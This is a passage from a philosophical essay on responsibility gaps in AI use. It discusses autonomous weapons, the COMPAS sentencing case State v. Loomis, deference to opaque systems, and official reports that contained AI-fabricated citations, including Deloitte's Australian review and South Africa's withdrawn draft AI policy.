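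Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, notes that Nyholm does not claim to have a fully worked-out theory, and offers a definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that, in every relevantly similar situation, the outcome would occur if she gave the order and would not occur if she did not. If she orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound, she controls whether it does so. Suppose instead that she orders it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the weapon wrongly classifies some surrendering soldiers as legitimate targets and bombs them.

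| Outcome | If she orders the patrol | If she does not | Does she control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon bombs these soldiers | Occurs in some similar situations | Never occurs | No |
| The weapon is on patrol and may or may not bomb someone | Always occurs | Never occurs | Yes |

Himmelreich argues that the commander can be responsible because she controls whether anyone in the region faces the risk, even though she does not control the deaths of these particular soldiers. He imagines a killer with two captives and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. The commander can also be responsible even if she hoped for a different result. Similarly, if the head of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt to save a climber, and both the climber and a ranger die, she has to answer for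 the decision. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she knew and how carefully she weighed the danger.

This view requires Himmelreich to deny something that most people would want to say, that the commander is responsible for bombing these soldiers. He accepts that responsibility requires control and that she did not control the bombing, which together imply that she is not responsible for it. He holds her responsible only for the risk. Other philosophers would say that she is responsible for the bombing. On Fischer and Ravizza's less demanding notion of control, she arguably did control it. Someone who traces responsibility back to earlier acts, as with the driver who knows that he has epilepsy, could say that she is responsible for the bombing without having controlled it.

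Sparrow could object that a dead soldier's family wants to know why the weapon bombed him, but the commander can explain only why she sent it out. Sparrow's case is also harder for Himmelreich to answer than a case of mistaken identity, because the weapon knows that the soldiers are surrendering. Still, a commander who sends out a weapon capable of revenge is taking a fairly obvious risk.

If responsibility follows control over risk, it may not belong mainly to the officer. Suppose tests suggest that a weapon will attack surrendering soldiers on one patrol in 10,000. An officer who orders one patrol takes a very small risk. If the patrols are independent of one another, a ministry that plans 5,000 of them accepts a 39 per cent chance of at least one such attack (1 − 0.9999^5,000 ≈ 0.39). The officer may have had good reason to think that nothing would go wrong on her patrol, but the ministry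 has no such reason to think that nothing will go wrong across the whole programme.

### The weapon, and anyone Sparrow left out

Sparrow rules out the weapon as the responsible party because he thinks responsibility requires that punishment make sense, and he doubts that a machine could suffer in a way that would count as punishment. A machine that did suffer would have a moral claim on us, and then there would be little point in sending it to war in place of human soldiers. He thinks machines will for a long time be like child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but do not understand enough to be responsible for what they do.

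Sparrow says that when child soldiers kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. This is hard to believe, because a warlord who gives a rifle to a ten-year-old seems more to blame for what follows than one who arms an adult, since the child cannot be responsible. We can't assume that users of autonomous weapons are to blame in the same way. Recruiting children is wrong however well they fight, while Sparrow is still trying to establish that using these weapons is wrong. But the comparison does show that a person can be to blame for choosing a killer he cannot control.

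Daniel Tigard doubts that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices that people can extend to new kinds of things. We might look for the source of a wrong in a machine's design, demand an explanation of what it did, or correct the machine, even if we cannot make it suffer. Tigard can therefore reject the premise that the weapon cannot be held responsible without showing that machines have feelings. But if holding the weapon responsible means repairing it, the families of the dead may reasonably object that this is not the kind of responsibility they were asking about.

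Sparrow considers individuals and the machine, but not institutions. On Pettit's theory, a defence ministry or an army can be responsible in its own right, which would make the unstated fifth premise false. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap always turns into an older problem. If only individuals can be responsible, the apparent gap is the problem of many hands, and if groups can be responsible too, it is a problem of collective agency.

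This may dismiss the gap too quickly. Everyone who worked on the weapon might have a good excuse, as could happen in Petrie's case. Anyone who relies instead on collective agency accepts that an organisation with no feelings can be responsible, and so needs another reason to deny that the weapon can be.

### Which kind of responsibility is missing?

Sparrow gives several reasons for his premise about just war. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he says, we treat them like vermin. Their families deserve to know who is responsible for the deaths and why they happened. And the laws of war would be useless if we could not identify the people who break them. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, but rejects weapons whose nature makes this typical. He objects to anti-personnel mines on similar grounds, because nobody decides whom they kill.

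The premise cannot require that someone be to blame for every death, because a soldier who lawfully kills an enemy in battle does nothing blameworthy. It is more plausible if "responsible" means only answerable. But then the programmers and the commander seem to be reasonable candidates, since Sparrow's main reason for excluding them is that it would be unfair to blame or punish them.

Sparrow could reply that there must be someone who would deserve blame if a killing turned out to be wrong. An ordinary soldier meets this condition, because he would be to blame if he shot prisoners. But if an autonomous weapon often kills prisoners, whoever keeps sending it out is reckless and deserves blame. If it does so very rarely, the deaths resemble the accidents that Sparrow is willing to tolerate. His point about respect still stands, and it applies even to the weapon's lawful killings, because no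 human being decided that this particular person should die. That is a serious objection to autonomous weapons, but one could make it even if it were clear whom to blame when they go wrong.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who speak of "the" responsibility gap run together at least four problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | An automated car crashes, and the driver, the manufacturer and the software suppliers all have good excuses |
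| Moral accountability | The ability to explain one's reasons to other people | A doctor cannot tell a patient the grounds for a diagnosis that she reached with an AI system |
| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can obtain from public bodies | Contractors that run welfare software for American states cannot or will not say why it made mistakes |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | Soldiers know the laws of war but lack the training to use a new AI weapon lawfully |

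Matthias and Sparrow are concerned with culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the other responsibility gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Robodebt, for example, created a gap in public accountability using simple arithmetic. These cases are easier to deal with than Sparrow's because somebody usually chose the arrangement that left people without an explanation, and somebody can change it. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues that there is no culpability gap, only gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

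Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think neither better software nor new liability rules will close all four gaps. They recommend designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and suits the abilities of the people in it. This kind of remedy is more useful before a harm than after one, because it can guide how an army trains its soldiers but does not settle whom a court should convict.

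John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) describes a gap that arises when people want to punish someone for a harm but no one deserves the punishment. When someone suffers harm, people look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish. Danaher cites experiments in which people matched punishment to blameworthiness, sometimes even when they said they favoured deterrence. He argues that as robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But the robots will lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and the makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it.

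Someone who believes in punishing people strictly as they deserve need not see a gap here, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but thinks the frustrated desire to punish is itself dangerous, because people may pick a scapegoat or lose faith in courts that convict nobody. He recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Americans executed for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. A rule that made company directors answer for their robots in the same way could produce similar injustices. Danaher is less worried about compensation, which strict liability or public insurance could provide. He also sees a possible benefit in the gap, since people who have nobody to punish might become more interested in preventing harm.

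Peter Königs is not convinced that responsibility gaps would be a problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he complains that their defenders have not made clear when they occur, and he rejects both the fear that they would have bad consequences and Sparrow's premise about just war. Himmelreich has a related worry. He defines a responsibility gap as a case in which an agent that cannot be responsible does something for which nobody is responsible, though a human who did the same thing would be. He notes that animals can meet this definition too, and few people think that an attack by a wild bear leaves a troubling gap in responsibility. But people build and deploy autonomous weapons, unlike wild bears. If Königs is right, we can accept the gap and concentrate on making weapons safer, but we would have to tell the families of the soldiers in Sparrow's example that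 we have no obligation to satisfy their wish to hold someone responsible.

### Too many people to hold responsible

Maximilian Kiener thinks AI leaves us with too many responsible people (*AI and Responsibility*, 2024). He understands responsibility as answerability and argues that it can be strict, meaning it does not require fault. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type.

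Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken all possible care runs over a child through bad luck. He does not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the accident has nothing to do with him. The child's parents may ask him what happened and whether he was careful, and he owes them a reply. To explain why, Kiener uses the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, the same reason still counts in favour of doing the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Likewise, a driver who had an obligation to guard against accidents but has one anyway should answer to the people he has harmed.

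With AI, many people are in the driver's position. Suppose Carol has designed software that makes a car accelerate when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. The engineers, testers, regulators and safety consultants who contributed are answerable as well.

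On this view, the programmers and the commander of Sparrow's weapon are both answerable for the dead soldiers, even if nobody was at fault. So if responsibility means answerability, Kiener rejects Sparrow's premises about both of them. If someone objects that blame is still missing, he asks why we would need it once everyone involved has to explain themselves. He still allows blame where their explanations reveal that someone was at fault.

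Kiener acknowledges that holding dozens of people answerable for every accident is impractical, and that picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Sparrow's case raises a further difficulty, because each of those dozens might truthfully tell the families that she did her best, and the families would still not have heard from anyone who decided to bomb the soldiers. Strict answerability gives the families people to question, which is valuable, but not the kind of answer they would get from a human pilot on trial.

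One way to choose among the many people who might be held responsible is to let someone volunteer. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check" by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. One objection is that nobody can become responsible just by saying so. Kiener replies that the volunteer was already answerable along with many others, and that her offer makes it fair to single her out. That seems right for answerability and perhaps for liability, but it does not work for blame, because agreeing to take the blame does not make an innocent person guilty.

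The proposal would be useful even if there are no true responsibility gaps. According to *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), the most pressing danger is that commanders will use AI systems as a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgment. A general who has signed for a weapon before its first patrol will find it harder to claim afterwards that the machine made the decision.

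## Risk scores in sentencing: State v. Loomis and the view of AI as a source of belief

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in 2013 to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Judge Scott Horne of La Crosse County, Wisconsin, sentenced him after reading a report that rated him a high risk for further crime. The rating came from COMPAS, a program whose developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret. The dispute is over whether Horne had good enough grounds for what he believed about Loomis, which is the subject of the epistemic account. Nobody disputes that Horne imposed the sentence, and COMPAS, unlike Sparrow's weapon, did not act.

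### What the judge saw

Prosecutors thought Loomis had been the driver in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven the car only afterwards. The prosecutors dropped the shooting charges under a plea agreement, but Wisconsin law still let Horne take them into account. He did so because he found the prosecutors' version more consistent with the facts.

COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in the sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community".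 He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. According to the news organisation ProPublica, Loomis received another two and a half years for violating his parole.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a judge reading the scores would not know whether the program had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne refused, saying he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them.

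### What the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed

Loomis appealed, arguing that the scores had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair legal procedure. He lost in July 2016, and no justice dissented. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote for the majority that judges may consider COMPAS scores if they observe certain limits.

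Loomis had argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret method. Bradley replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as the number of times the police had arrested him (12), and could argue from other evidence that the scores were wrong. This would have helped him if someone had miscounted his arrests, but he had no way of finding out whether the program gave arrests too much weight. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took account of his sex. The two sides could not agree on how it did so, because the method was secret. Bradley held that including sex makes the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women.

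Under the ruling, a judge may use a score to divert a low-risk offender from prison, to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the terms of probation. The judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it must not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

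These rules are hard to follow together. If a judge concludes, partly from a score, that a man cannot live safely in the community, prison is more or less the only option left. Horne seems to have reasoned this way at the hearing, when he gave the risk assessment as one of his grounds for ruling out probation. Bradley relied on Horne's later explanation and concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight.

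The ruling also requires a written warning in any pre-sentence report that includes COMPAS scores. It has to tell the judge that:

- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
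- the program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
- COMPAS was designed for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads this learns that a score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that a judge who considers such a tool must put meaningful reasoning on the record. Freeman argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) that the court had failed to protect defendants' rights.

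Other states also let judges see such scores. By 2016 Kentucky required its judges to consider them, and Indiana's supreme court had encouraged their use. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling stood. Kansas and Idaho restricted secrecy more than Wisconsin did. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a man was entitled to see the full risk assessment a judge had used to set the terms of his probation. A 2019 Idaho law opened the state's pretrial risk assessment tools to public inspection and stopped developers from using trade secrecy to withhold them from defendants. Congress extended risk scoring to federal prisons through the First Step Act of 2018.

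The philosopher Christine Susienka writes in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that COMPAS was not intended to be used alone but in practice often is. She gives no figures, but Loomis's case is a reason to doubt that written warnings have much effect, because his report already carried one and the prosecutor still argued from the scores.

### What a "high risk" label supports

Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend. A tool correctly classifies 70 per cent of those who would reoffend and 70 per cent of those who would not.

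| | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 140 | 240 | 380 |
| Not labelled high risk | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 380 people labelled high risk, 140 would reoffend, which is 37 per cent. The share is this low because people who would not reoffend outnumber those who would by four to one, so the tool gives the label wrongly more often than correctly. A judge who hears that the tool is 70 per cent accurate might easily mistake the label for a 70 per cent chance of reoffending.

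The label is still informative, because people who have it are nearly four times as likely to reoffend as people who don't (37 per cent compared with about 10 per cent). Whether a 37 per cent chance is high enough depends on what the judge uses it to decide. It may be ample reason to offer someone drug treatment. But a judge who imprisoned all 380 people with the label to prevent crime would lock up 240 who would not have reoffended.

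Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a tool's value. A tool that labelled nobody high risk would be useless, yet it would classify 800 of the 1,000 defendants correctly, compared with 700 for this one.

The label's meaning also depends on the population. If half of the 1,000 defendants would reoffend, the same tool would correctly label 350 of them high risk and wrongly label 150, so a person with the label would have a 70 per cent chance of reoffending. A Wisconsin judge therefore could not tell from a national sample what "high risk" meant in Wisconsin. Studies of COMPAS elsewhere had given mixed results. A 2007 report for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A second California study, in 2010, found that the general score met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence score did not.

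The same arithmetic helps to explain a dispute about race. Bradley cites an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in which journalists found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Susienka remarks that much seems to depend on which conception of fairness one uses. Suppose that 20 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another would reoffend. If the tool makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups, a defendant labelled high risk has a 37 per cent chance of reoffending in the first group and a 70 per cent chance in the second. If the developer adjusts the tool so that the label implies the same chance in both groups, the error rates will differ, unless the tool is perfect. A judge who knows only that "some studies" have raised questions cannot tell which of these problems a score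 has, and so cannot correct for it.

### Van den Hoven: when a user cannot check

The epistemic account applies the knowledge condition to belief in a machine's output. Babushkina (2025), in *Ai, decisions, and the reasons to believe*, says that deciding responsibly with AI requires a person to evaluate her reasons for acting, including her reasons to believe the system. But sometimes a user cannot evaluate these reasons.

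Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, fears that people in computerised workplaces may become unable to think for themselves about what is right or to account to others for what they do. Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, reconstructs the argument van den Hoven published in 1998 about expert systems, which are programs that supply specialist information or advice. An air traffic controller, for example, may be told by such a system that a runway is clear. She has good reason to think the system is reliable but cannot assess its report herself. She cannot monitor what the computers are doing, they may contain errors that no test has revealed, and she has to decide at once without outside help. Van den Hoven concludes that she cannot rationally refuse to defer to the system, and he calls her condition "epistemic enslavement". He argues that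 because she does not know the grounds for what she accepts, she can neither decide for herself what to do nor fully justify it to others, so she is not morally responsible if planes collide.

Van den Hoven says that anyone with a task also has a "meta-task responsibility" to make sure that conditions allow her to do the task, and to do it without causing harm. Even if the controller had no choice in the moment, she may still be answerable for having worked with a system in conditions that left her none. Her responsibility would then be for something she did earlier, as in the case of the driver with epilepsy.

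Rooksby rejects both halves of the argument. She says that epistemic dependence is everywhere, since people rely in the same way on their mechanics and even their own glasses. She also says that it does not compel belief. If the controller can see a plane heading for the runway, she may believe her eyes and still act on the computer's report because it is usually more reliable than she is. The controller's defence is then that deferring was rational, which is weaker than having had no choice. Even a user who has to accept what a system reports may have a choice about how to respond. Rooksby takes from van den Hoven the case of French police officers who shot a driver dead because a computer had wrongly listed his car as stolen. The officers did not have to shoot, even if they were entitled to believe that the car was stolen.

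The police example fits sentencing well. Even if Horne was entitled to believe that Loomis was a high risk, the score did not prescribe a six-year sentence. Horne was also far from enslaved in van den Hoven's sense, because he did not have to decide within seconds and had a file of other evidence. Harker, the benefits official with ninety claims to decide in a day, is closer to being enslaved in that sense.

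Rooksby's second criticism concerns meta-task responsibility, the duty to make sure that one can carry out one's other duties. For example, a man who lives alone and has to feed his dog should make sure that he can get to the butcher. But in an organisation, she argues, the duty to make sure that everyone's tools and colleagues are reliable belongs to the group, which can then assign it to particular members. Ordinary employees cannot find faults that experts miss. Information systems also pass on what people enter into them, so a junior employee with this duty might have to investigate her own superiors. Rooksby recommends that organisations give staff time and training for any checking they are assigned, and safe ways to report problems.

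On this point she seems right, at least about COMPAS. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it as a statewide tool in 2012, and four years later nobody had completed a study of how well it predicted reoffending in Wisconsin. Horne could not have done such a study himself, but the department could have commissioned one, and its ignorance looks culpable once it knew that judges were reading the scores. The state supreme court could have kept the scores out of sentencing until the study was done. Instead it chose to tell judges that the study did not exist, which leaves each of them without information that only the state could provide. Horne still had a duty of his own, because he could read in the report what the scores were not for.

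### An authority, or one reason among others?

Even if the study had been done and had gone well, the judge would still have to decide how far to let a score replace her own assessment. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two answers. According to "AI preemptionism", if a system is a reliable authority in some field, its verdict should replace the user's own reasons. On the "total evidence" view, which Lange defends, the user treats the verdict as a further reason and combines it with the ones she already has.

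The case for preemption rests on the system's track record. Suppose a judge and a system each answer yes or no, their mistakes are independent, and the judge is right 70 per cent of the time and the system 90 per cent. In 100 cases they will disagree about 34 times. The system will be right in 27 of those and the judge in seven. If she can't tell which seven cases she has right, she will do best by always deferring to the system.

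Lange replies that a reliable system can still lack information that the user has, and that its success tempts people to assume it has taken everything into account. A human expert can usually give reasons, and she may hesitate or contradict herself, which makes others more cautious. An opaque system that returns only a verdict gives neither reasons nor these warning signs. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with its verdict may have no reasons at all, and may lose the ability to notice when the system is wrong.

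Lange's user defers by default, but withholds or revisits her deference in four situations: the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. This is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests, since a user who finds none of the four defers, but in practice it differs because she has to keep looking for them.

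A judge in Loomis's case could easily have found reasons to doubt the COMPAS score. Northpointe designed COMPAS for a purpose other than sentencing, Wisconsin had not validated it, and there was some evidence of bias. Lange accepts that few current systems will easily qualify as authorities.

But treating a score as one reason among others is also difficult if its method is secret, because reasons can overlap. Horne listed Loomis's history and the risk assessment as separate grounds for ruling out probation. According to Northpointe's guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history. To that extent he counted the same arrests twice, once from the file and once through COMPAS. Horne said he used the scores to corroborate his findings, but a score corroborates very little to the extent that it is based on the same file. A judge who does not know how much of a score comes from facts she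 has already weighed cannot know how much it should change her view. Bradley's requirement that other factors independently support the sentence does not solve this, because a judge can meet it without knowing how much the score added.

### Is proven reliability enough?

Some philosophers think that users of an opaque system need no explanation of its outputs if it is reliable enough. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, attributes the fullest version of this view to Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma. On their view, a doctor is justified in trusting the chemotherapy dose a system recommends if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Reliability depends on test results, on how people specified, coded, used and maintained the system, and on whether experts regard its inputs as relevant. A program that predicted criminality from photographs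 of faces would not count as reliable, however well it did in tests. Others add that doctors often use treatments that work for reasons nobody understands, and that insisting on explanations would harm patients if explainable systems are less accurate. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, similarly argues that doctors can use opaque systems accountably without explanations.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that people responsibly defer to doctors and structural engineers whose reasoning they could not follow without years of training. Ross thinks people might use opaque AI ethically on the same terms, provided they can show it is trustworthy without having to understand it. The obvious way to show this for COMPAS in Wisconsin was the study that nobody had done, so COMPAS also fell short of Durán and Jongsma's standard.

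Buijsman argues that proven reliability would not be enough even if the only aim were better decisions, because people can still make poor decisions with an accurate system. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters with a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those with one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort. If judges respond in the same way, a more accurate version of COMPAS could lead to worse sentences.

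It is less clear whether explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that in most experiments the usual techniques for explaining an AI system's output have helped little or not at all. He thinks this is because they don't yet give people real understanding, and he points to a few studies in which explanations designed for the particular task did reduce overreliance. It is reasonable to hope that better explanations will help, but the evidence is thin.

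Buijsman's argument from correction is stronger. Seeing the data behind a decision lets people challenge the facts, but to challenge the reasoning they must know what it was. Loomis could have disputed the figure of 12 arrests, but not how the program treated arrests, because Northpointe would not reveal this. An institution that cannot hear such objections will also find it harder to learn from its mistakes. Buijsman adds that even if outcomes were no better, people have an interest in being able to speak up for themselves when a decision may change their lives.

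Buijsman concludes that the decision needs explaining, but the system can remain opaque if people use it at the right stage of the process. At one health insurance company, an AI system screens claims and automatically pays those that score well. The others go to an employee, who evaluates them without help from the AI. Anyone whose claim the company refuses can therefore get an explanation from the employee who worked out the reasons.

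A court could try something similar by using scores only to divert low-risk offenders from prison, one of the uses that Bradley permits, and withholding them from the judge in every other case. In the example above, 620 of the 1,000 defendants would be candidates for diversion, and the other 380 would come before a judge who saw no label. But if she knew that the system had already diverted the low-risk defendants, she could infer that any defendant who came before her was high risk. To prevent this, the court would have to mix in some low-risk defendants or keep her from knowing about the screening.

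The two sides are partly answering different questions. A risk score's proven reliability can entitle a judge to believe that a defendant belongs to a group in which 37 per cent reoffend, but it cannot by itself justify the sentence, which also depends on how serious the crime was and how much liberty it is fair to take from someone to protect others. The judge has to be able to give reasons for her conclusions about seriousness and fairness, wherever her beliefs about risk come from.

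### Someone who owns the decision

Susienka's objection would apply even to a perfect score. She argues that a person facing a life-changing judgment is owed a decision by a human who appreciates what it means for that person's life and accepts responsibility for it. She calls this "bearing the moral weight". A judge who merely reports a system's conclusion does not bear it, even if human experts would have reached the same one. Such a judge wrongs the person by failing to show what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply as a person. Susienka believes AI systems cannot give this respect because they lack self-consciousness and do not share human vulnerability. She concludes that in at least some high-stakes cases people have a right to a human decision.

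She also says, less convincingly, that a defendant deserves a judgment about his own case, not a report about people who resemble him in a few respects. A judge who predicts from experience that a man will reoffend also relies on what similar people have done, usually with a smaller and less carefully recorded sample. If group statistics fail to respect the individual, so do most human predictions. The demand for someone to bear the weight does not depend on this point.

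The natural reply is that a human can review the output and sign the sentence. Susienka doubts that this is enough, because people who supervise such systems are under pressure to accept their output and may end up as moral crumple zones, as Harker could. Her doubt is reasonable for supervisors who have neither the time nor the standing to disagree. But a judge who has an afternoon for the case and full authority to ignore the score can accept a machine's estimate of the risk, as she might accept a psychiatrist's, and still decide for herself what to do about it.

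A harder objection is that guaranteeing defendants a human decision, out of respect for them, could keep some of them in prison. Suppose a far better system would spare 100 of the 240 wrongly labelled people from prison, but only if judges followed it without exception. Many of those 100 would probably give up being seen by a judge in exchange for their freedom. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered from biased courts might prefer an AI judge, and that a society might decide the trade is worth making, as long as it admits what it is giving up. The right to a human decision is therefore better understood as one that defendants can choose whether to claim.

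In Loomis's case a human judge, Horne, decided the sentence in open court and gave reasons. He later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. If so, the decision was his own and the scores were unnecessary. If he was mistaken about his own reasoning, as people often are, then the sentence was based partly on a calculation that neither he nor Loomis could examine, and he could not have explained that part to Loomis, however willing he was to take responsibility for it.

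## A government report with invented references: who vouches for AI-written advice

In July 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations an independent review of the computer system that automates penalties for people on benefits. The report, which cost A$440,000, cited works that did not exist and attributed invented words to the judge who had heard Deanna Amato's challenge to her Robodebt debt.

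Judge Horne received a numerical score from COMPAS with a warning attached, whereas Deloitte gave the department footnoted prose that looked like the work of people who had read the sources.

### How the errors came to light

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of it, and the title seemed to be outside her field. In Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, he recalls thinking that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

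The department learned of the problem from a journalist. Tania Rishniw, one of its deputy heads, forwarded the journalist's questions to Deloitte on 22 August under the heading *Urgent response requested* (2025). Crawford had confirmed that two books listed under her name did not exist. The report also gave a false title to a real article by Terry Carney and cited it to support a point about software design that had little to do with his argument.

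In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own platform built on OpenAI's models, for two late tasks, shortening a summary of the Amato case and completing and formatting the citations. The staff had been trained to check such output against the sources. They reviewed it and corrected some errors but missed others.

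Deloitte also told Finance that it had informed the client department of the cause. Rishniw disputed this. Her department had agreed to one use of AI, a tool based on an OpenAI model that helped analyse the system's code. When the false references were discovered, she wrote, Deloitte apologised for them but never mentioned AI. At her request, Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587, which was about 22 per cent of the total.

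The first version of the report did not disclose any use of AI. The corrected version, which the department published in October, disclosed the code-analysis tool but not the tools that had caused the errors. This omission misled at least one reader, Jacobs, who wrote in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund* that the code-analysis tool had produced the false references.

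Deloitte and the department maintained that the recommendations still stood. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations with such a foundation. The reference list had shrunk from 141 works to 127. If the missing works had supported the recommendations, removing them should have weakened the case, and if they had not, it is hard to see why the report cited them. According to Rudge, the authors used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it. But much of the review concerned software code, and that part may be sound despite the faulty references.

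### South Africa's draft AI policy

The South African government made the same mistake without involving a consultant. In April 2026, after Cabinet approved it, the communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment. News24 then reported that some of the sources were fictitious. According to CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, at least six of the 67 academic citations were false.

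The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him denying that the failure was "a mere technical issue". TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026) reports that his department suspended two officials. The home affairs department also suspended two officials over false references in a different policy paper.

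Malatsi later said that his office had examined the substance closely from the first draft. He admits in iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* that it didn't scrutinize the references, because he assumed honest staff would declare any reliance on AI.

Deloitte's client could ask for money back under a contract, but in South Africa there was nobody to ask for a refund, so the consequences fell on officials and on the policy. Malatsi now hopes to bring the policy back to Cabinet by March 2027. He was willing to explain what had gone wrong, but his department has been less forthcoming about the new draft. When Parliament's communications committee expected an update in November 2026, the official responsible for the policy said she had no mandate to lead the delegation, according to iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

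### Whose word is it?

One of Deloitte's footnotes cited pages 47 to 49 of a book by Crawford. Readers take such a footnote to mean that somebody has opened the book at those pages, but they wouldn't assume anything like this from a risk score. Philosophers use "testimony" for what we learn from other people's word. It normally comes from a speaker who takes responsibility for its truth and can be asked to justify it. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's output is testimony, something more like an instrument reading, or neither.

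*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which is mainly about what AI systems output about their own inner states, argues that people who reason from AI output and act on it have already granted it some standing as evidence, and should assess it as they would assess testimony from anyone else. This is a good argument for consistency, but it does not show that there is a speaker behind the output, since people also reason from thermometers and act on them.

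*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes a position closer to the thermometer. A model may be incapable of assertion because it intends nothing, but it might still produce "quasi-assertions". These might pass on knowledge as long as stored information reliably causes them. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) sets two conditions, reference and causation, for treating a model's self-descriptions as evidence. Roughly, the words must pick out the thing they seem to report, and that thing must have helped produce them. A citation that a model copied correctly from Deloitte's source list would pass a similar test. An invented one would fail because there is no book for it to refer to, but the two look alike on the page.

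According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model's output is not testimony, because no speaker assumes responsibility for it. The model only inherits traces of testimony from its training text. The paper predicts that these traces will preserve the general features of a practice better than the identity of sources or their exact words. Deloitte's errors fit this prediction well. Crawford is a real legal scholar who has written about the rule of law, and the journal and year given for Carney's article were right, but the titles were wrong and the judge's words were made up.

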